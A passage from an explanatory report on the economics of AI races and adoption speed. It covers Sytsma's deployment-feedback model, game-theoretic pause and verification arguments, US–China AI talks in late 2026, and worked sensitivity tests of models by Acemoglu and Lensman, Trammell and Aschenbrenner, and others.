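Slow adoption looks harmless in these games because states compete only to build AI. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives adoption a role by assuming that using AI improves the technology.

The model follows a leading economy and a follower. Let x be the gap between them in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they deploy it. Once any head start from outside the model has ended, and while neither economy is short of hardware, the gaps change as follows:

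dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

The two λ terms are normally negative, because followers imitate and catch up. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by generating data, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. If both λ terms are negative, the lead feeds on itself when

βρ > λx × λz

With both λ terms at −0.14, a gap would halve in about five years without feedback. If the feedback terms β and ρ are both 0.1, equal gaps in quality and deployment take 17 years to halve. If both are 0.2, the gaps double every 12 years, even if quality does not accelerate its own improvement.

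A country that restricts adoption can then lose its technological position. With β at 0.2, a country that deploys AI about 10% less widely than an otherwise equal rival initially falls behind in quality by about 2% a year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the technology advances at the same pace even if schools and banks wait to adopt it.

The leading country may still pull away when chips are scarce, because it can spend its extra income from AI on more chips and data centres, which allow wider use and faster learning. A country that adopts slowly may therefore lose investment as well as data.

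This is a good reason to count adoption as part of the race, but a weak argument for rejecting every restriction on it. Sytsma's model has a single measure of deployment, but some uses presumably teach developers much more than others. Keeping chatbots out of primary schools, for example, might reduce capability very little. The values of β and ρ are also very uncertain. In Sytsma's simulations, some plausible combinations let the follower catch up, while others lead to extreme dominance.

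The model measures economic advantage rather than catastrophe, and its most extreme category is a hundredfold gap in income. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that countries can deploy it reliably. The model also leaves out misaligned AI, misuse and loss of control. The results therefore cannot show that the leader's victory would be safer. But they suggest why a government might treat W as close to 1. They also suggest why a follower might hurry, because Sytsma finds that intervention works much better while the gap is small.

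### Racing, agreement and verification

The case for racing is strongest when the home country really is more careful than its rival, has a lead that restraint would forfeit, and faces a rival that would not slow down in response. Critics of a moratorium cite Chinese ambitions as evidence for the last condition. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a plan for superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, with more than $53 billion of investment. He announced it in September 2025, a month before the call for a prohibition, so it shows how ambitious the company was but not how it would respond to American restraint. Still, if the United States had halted alone, it would have had no assurance that Alibaba would stop.

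An agreement avoids that problem if both countries keep to it, because neither gains ground. In the leadership example, total risk falls from 13% to 8.4% if the home country cuts its risk to 6%, the rival cuts its own to 14%, and the home country's chance of leading stays at 70%. That is lower than under unilateral restraint, even when the rival responds by easing off.

How much trust an agreement needs depends on what the states fear. Under Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, with two equally capable states, a government with C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. With C at 5, it needs to be only 20% sure. Verification can provide some of this confidence and can deter cheating where trust alone would fail.

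At C = 1, for example, a state that secretly races while its rival pauses raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.57. If the rival finds out in time to race on equal terms, the cheating state's payoff falls to 0.275, so a 25% chance of timely discovery is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Discovery after the cheating state has won does not deter cheating, so the speed of an inspection matters as much as its accuracy.

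*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests monitoring computing hardware, commissioning independent safety audits and requiring developers to be able to explain how their models work inside. If these checks show that a rival is far from deployment, the leader can take more care. Near the end of a race, however, the same openness could be dangerous, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining these checks with a share of the gains for the loser.

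As another precaution, inspectors might confirm that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit on training without disclosing how good the resulting models were. Roussel and colleagues expect states to be more willing to pause when they are less sure who is ahead, and this secrecy would help preserve that uncertainty. But if Sytsma is right about learning from deployment, countries could still compete through adoption if the agreement limited only training.

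### American and Chinese talks by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risk, but they have not agreed to slow down. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. The next day, the White House announced that the countries had established a dialogue on risks and benefits and would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. China confirmed both (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

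On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would directly address the rival's level of risk. If it cut that risk from 20% to 15% in the leadership example, the total would fall from 13% to 11.5% without either country slowing down, provided neither responded to safer systems by racing harder.

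Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

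The understanding covers how armed forces use AI, so even full compliance would not limit the development of more powerful systems. The incident channel could give one government earlier warning of a failure in the other's laboratories, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or that a separate session of the dialogue had taken place in November. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

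Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Such controls aim to preserve the American lead. In the invented example, if they raised the home country's chance of leading from 70% to 80%, the total risk would fall from 13% to 12%. But the total risk would rise if the rival cut enough corners to push its own risk above 25%.

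On 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). In Roussel and colleagues' terms, that remark implies a W close to 1, where a pause is hardest to sustain.

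## Testing how far an answer depends on its assumptions

The outcome of a race between two countries can turn on a single assumption, such as how much a state loses by coming second. Models of adoption and growth can be just as sensitive. Anyone who hears that faster AI is safer, or more dangerous, can look for the assumptions that matter by taking seven steps in order:

1. Name the outcome. It could be the chance of a catastrophe within some period, the chance that one ever happens, the damage from a disaster, or welfare.
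2. Say what goes faster: adoption, AI development, safety work or all technology together.
3. Locate the source of the risk, which may be the use of AI, the existence of capable systems or each new step in development.
4. Ask how people discover harm.
5. Ask what they can reverse once they have discovered it.
6. Let governments, firms and rival states respond.
7. Vary the numbers, first one at a time and then together.

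### A claim worked through

Suppose a minister wants to put AI agents into every government office over two years instead of six, and claims this will make a serious failure less likely. Here, the outcome is the chance of a failure before engineers fix a hidden flaw in the agents, and the variable that changes is the speed of adoption.

If the risk from the flaw comes from the government's own use, the annual chance of failure rises in proportion to the share of offices that have the agents, reaching 1% when they all do. If the risk comes from criminals exploiting the same agents elsewhere, the annual chance is 1% from the start. Engineers may find the flaw after the equivalent of two years of use by the whole government, or through tests that finish in year four whatever the government does.

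| Source of risk | How engineers find the flaw | Two-year rollout | Six-year rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | Government use | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Government use | Tests | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Agents elsewhere | Government use | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Agents elsewhere | Tests | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The minister is right only in the third case. In the first, speed makes no difference because the engineers need the same amount of use to find the flaw, and that use carries the same risk whether it takes three years or five.

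This tie disappears, and the fast schedule becomes riskier, if adoption is hard to reverse. Suppose half of the offices that have the agents at the time of the discovery cannot install the fix for another ten years. By then, all offices have them on the fast schedule, compared with 82% on the slow one. The chance of failure becomes 6.8% on the fast schedule and 5.9% on the slow one.

The fast and slow rollouts would no longer carry equal risk if faster adoption changed how suppliers or the government behaved. The fast rollout would carry a 3.0% risk if suppliers rushed to win contracts and raised the annual hazard by half, but a 1.0% risk if wide use led the government to write stricter rules that halved the hazard.

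Evidence about where the risk comes from and how engineers find flaws would settle whether the minister is right. A better estimate of the hazard would not settle it, because changing the 1% figure would not change the ranking in any row of the table, as long as both schedules used the same figure.

### The main models compared

The same questions show why the main models reach different conclusions.

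| Model | What speed changes | Result | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman, adoption | How many sectors a disaster can trap | Adoption should start slowly | Adopters can always go back |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, development | AI's output and the damage it can do | Faster progress calls for slower adoption after an initial period | Damage does not grow with capability, or the discount rate is slightly higher |
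| Gans | How much use there is to reveal harm | A moderately pessimistic planner should adopt early | Tests reveal harm without use |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Time spent at each level of technology | Faster progress lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens | Safety improves only with the calendar |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, transition risk | How many new steps happen at once | With policy fixed, faster progress raises risk if steps are more dangerous together | Policy becomes strict enough in response |
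| Jones | How soon society gets rich | A rich enough society should stop using AI | AI also lengthens lives |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources left for safety | More firms bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous | The extra competitor is much more careful |
| Choi and colleagues | Time for testing before release | Firms may release too early | The first firm keeps little of the market |
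| Roussel and colleagues | Each state's chance of winning and of losing control | Both states pause if catastrophe is costly enough | Governments think losing the race is almost as bad |

### Raising the discount rate by one point

A small change to one of the numbers behind the second row of the table reverses the paper's most surprising result. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, which they chose to match a risk-free interest rate of 4%. The next table shows optimal adoption in year 30, if no disaster has happened, at higher discount rates with everything else unchanged (own arithmetic from the formula in their appendix).

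| Discount rate | AI grows 2.6% a year | AI grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 29% | 14% |
| 4.3% | 38% | 36% |
| 4.5% | 43% | 51% |
| 5% | 58% | 89% |

By year 30, the faster-improving technology should have spread about half as far as the slower one at a 4% discount rate, but about one and a half times as far at 5%. The ranking changes at roughly 4.3%. At 5%, the faster technology is ahead from the first adoption until every sector uses it, around year 32. The slower one reaches every sector around year 36.

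The result is so sensitive because it depends on the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. If permanent damage grows at 3.8% a year, raising the discount rate to 5% cuts its present value from 500 to 83 times its initial annual amount. If the damage grows at 2.6%, the same change cuts the multiple only from 71 to 42. A higher discount rate therefore removes most of the extra caution that fast growth had justified.

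If the growth rate also rises by a point, the original result returns. With a 5% discount rate and 4.8% growth, adoption in year 30 should be 21%, compared with 58% at 2.6% growth.

A rate of 5% is at least as reasonable as 4%. In models where extra consumption matters less to richer people, the interest rate equals the discount rate plus γ times the growth of consumption, where γ is the curvature of utility. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a discount rate of 2%, a γ of 1.5 and growth of 2%, which imply an interest rate of 5%. Putting their 2% discount rate directly into Acemoglu and Lensman's formula makes the value of future output infinite, so the formula gives no answer.

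Comparing only two growth rates also misses a peak in optimal adoption between them. Even at the paper's original 4% discount rate, optimal adoption in year 30 rises with the new technology's growth rate until that rate reaches about 3%. It is zero at 2.2% growth, 29% at 2.6%, 40% at 3% and 14% at 3.8%.

### Changing the other inputs

The next calculations return to the 4% discount rate and change one other input at a time, again for year 30.

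| Change | AI grows 2.6% a year | AI grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 14% |
| Initial chance of disaster 10% instead of 20% | 81% | 33% |
| Initial chance of disaster 40% | 3% | 5% |
| Average wait for disaster 10 years instead of 20 | 79% | 32% |
| Average wait for disaster 40 years | 29% | 14% |
| Chance of being unable to go back 25% instead of 50% | 73% | 30% |
| Chance of being unable to go back 100% | 7% | 6% |

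Optimal adoption at 2.6% growth therefore ranges from 3% to 81%, although no input changes by more than a factor of two. The effect of faster growth is more stable than the level of adoption. It changes direction only when the initial chance of disaster is 40%, and only temporarily. By year 40, adoption in that case is 22% at 2.6% growth and 11% at 3.8%.

The arrival rate of disasters has two opposing effects. If the average wait is ten years, a disaster is more likely in any given year while society still expects one, but thirty years without one are much stronger evidence that none is coming. By year 30, the second effect outweighs the first. If the average wait is 40 years, the two effects happen to cancel in year 30, but adoption would be higher than in the original case in year 20 (9% instead of 3%) and lower in year 40 (57% instead of 78%).

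In their first proposition, Acemoglu and Lensman show that a higher arrival rate lowers adoption if society's belief is held fixed. They warn that this gives only partial effects, since a higher arrival rate also makes the belief fall faster.

Changing two inputs together can also matter. With a 5% discount rate and a 40% initial chance of disaster, adoption in year 30 is 14% at 2.6% growth and 33% at 3.8%. The higher discount rate still reverses the effect of growth, but adoption is far below the 58% and 89% reached when only the discount rate is changed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) provide the program behind their graphs in *Code for: Regulating Transformative Technologies*, so readers can try other combinations.

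### Finding the safest speed

The fifth row of the comparison concerns transition risk, but a society may face state risk too. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Let a be the cumulative state risk, and c the cumulative transition risk, of crossing the dangerous levels of technology at today's speed.

Doubling the speed halves state risk and, if the transition hazard rises with the square of speed, doubles transition risk. Total cumulative risk is then

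R(v) = a/v + c × v

Its slope is −a/v² + c. Setting this to zero gives the safest speed:

v = √(a/c)

The table applies the formula to two invented cases (own arithmetic).

| | a = 0.10, c = 0.05 | a = 0.02, c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safest speed | 1.41 times today's | 0.45 times today's |
| Chance of catastrophe at today's speed | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| At the safest speed | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| At twice today's speed | 13.9% | 18.9% |

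A small acceleration lowers the risk if a is larger than c and raises it if a is smaller. In the first case, the reduction is slight and disappears if the speed doubles. A 40% increase in speed would lower the risk, but tripling the speed would raise the chance of catastrophe to 16.8%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate "may easily be high", referring to situations where state risk is much larger than transition risk. If a were 0.10 and c were 0.001, the safest speed would be ten times today's. The formula covers only societies that eventually cross all the dangerous levels, so it cannot show whether a permanent halt would be safer.

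The exponent matters as much as a and c. In the first case, if the transition hazard rose with speed to an exponent of 1.5, the safest speed would be 2.5 times today's. With an exponent of 3, it would be exactly today's speed. With an exponent of 1, transition risk would not depend on speed, and going faster would always be safer.

The answer also changes if acceleration shortens only part of the state risk. Suppose half of it lasts until a fixed date, perhaps because vulnerable power grids cannot be replaced any faster. Only the other half of a then belongs in the formula for the safest speed, and in the first case that speed falls from 1.41 to 1.

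If the two cases in the table are equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe is 12.6% at today's speed. The best single speed, about 0.9 times today's, lowers this only to 12.5%. Finding out which case is true and then choosing the best speed for it would lower the average to 10.9%, so in this example research into where the risk comes from helps far more than slightly adjusting the speed without knowing.

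### How well anyone has measured the inputs

The 20% chance of disaster that Acemoglu and Lensman use is double the median of about 10% in a 2022 survey of AI experts. The doubling is a judgement, and it lowers optimal adoption in year 30 from 81% to 29% at 2.6% growth. The survey also does not give the arrival rate, because the chance that something will ever happen does not show when it will.

The risk figures in different models vary enormously, partly because they describe different events.

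| Source of the figure | Event and period | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Existential catastrophe from any human cause, next ten years | 1.1% |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Disaster that society survives, first ten years | 7.9% |
| Jones | Extinction during ten years of AI use | 9.5% or 18.1% |
| AI Futures Project | Loss of control during 18 months of very rapid progress | 75% |

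None of these figures comes from observed frequencies. Averaging them would also be wrong, because a loss of control during a burst of progress and a disaster that society survives are different events.

Estimates of growth also vary widely. The 2023 McKinsey forecast that Acemoglu and Lensman use is for an extra 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points of American growth a year. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow by roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times its current rate. This is a threshold, not a forecast of how fast AI will make the economy grow.

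Acemoglu and Lensman's formula requires a discount rate above the technology's growth rate. With the old technology growing at 2%, the top of McKinsey's range would require a discount rate above 5.6%, and growth of 30% would require one above 30%. At a 30% discount rate, a loss ten years away would count for 5% of its size. Testing a sustained growth explosion in this model therefore means almost ignoring the future.

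A growth forecast for the whole economy is also an awkward measure of how fast AI improves, because the forecast already depends on an assumed rate of adoption, which the model is supposed to determine. For example, if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to overall growth while only 30% of the economy uses it, growth in that 30% must be about 2 points higher.

Even a perfect forecast of GDP might be a poor guide to AI's capabilities. Trammell (2025) calls GDP a "bizarrely constructed object" that need not be connected to what people normally mean by technological capacity. AI could become much more dangerous without a matching rise in measured output, or output could rise only because firms make better use of existing models.

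The survey dates from 2022 and the McKinsey forecast from 2023, so neither reflects the AI systems of 2026. Newer estimates might be higher or lower.

### Doubt about a number and doubt about the form

Someone who doubts that the chance of disaster is 20% can rerun the model with 10% and 40%. Testing the assumption that damage grows with AI's capability requires changing the equation, because the assumption stays in place whatever numbers are used.

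With 2.6% growth, the original model puts optimal adoption in year 20 at 3%. Halving the initial chance of disaster raises it to about 25%. Holding damage constant as AI improves, as Acemoglu and Lensman do in their appendix, raises it to about 90%. Someone applying the model to a particular harm should therefore decide which version fits that harm before looking for better estimates of its inputs.

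Better surveys would help with the first kind of doubt, but the second requires evidence about how harm happens. For example, stronger AI models might cause larger losses when misused, or incidents might become more frequent when laboratories release models closer together. Until that evidence exists, reporting the result from each version of an economic model is more informative than combining them into one figure. An average of 3% and 90% would suggest adoption in nearly half the economy, which neither version supports.

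The discount rate is partly a choice. Interest rates show how people trade present against future consumption, but not how much weight a government should give to people who are not yet born. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about AI and disagree about how fast it should be adopted.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the second kind of doubt in the 2024 version of their paper. They write that if plausible models overturn their result, only empirical work can answer the questions this raises. Most of the reversals in the comparison of models also raise questions that only empirical work can answer, because they depend on how harm arises or how people respond to it.

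### Results that are easy to misread

The most common mistake is to read a result about welfare as a result about risk. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% increases optimal adoption of the faster-growing technology in year 30 from 14% to 89%. The chance of a disaster within those 30 years is 15.5% in both cases, but if the disaster came in year 30, the annual damage would be about 13 times as large at the higher level of adoption. The planner accepts this larger potential damage because the higher discount rate gives future damage less weight. The calculation therefore supports faster adoption without showing that it is safer.

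A long-run result may also not hold over the next few decades. A reader of an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked online why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. The time horizon matters in the 2024 simulation. An immediate ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of eventual survival, but in a rough calculation from the same parameters, it also raises the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years from 3.2% to 3.7%. The leap lowers cumulative risk only over horizons longer than about a century.

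Another mistake is to use a result that depends on strict regulation as an argument against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a 2023 manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and they say their paper does not support that view. If the planner in their simulation never gave up any consumption for safety, the chance of catastrophe over the next 100 years would be 27% with 2% growth and 74% with 4% growth. Catastrophe would eventually be certain at either rate.
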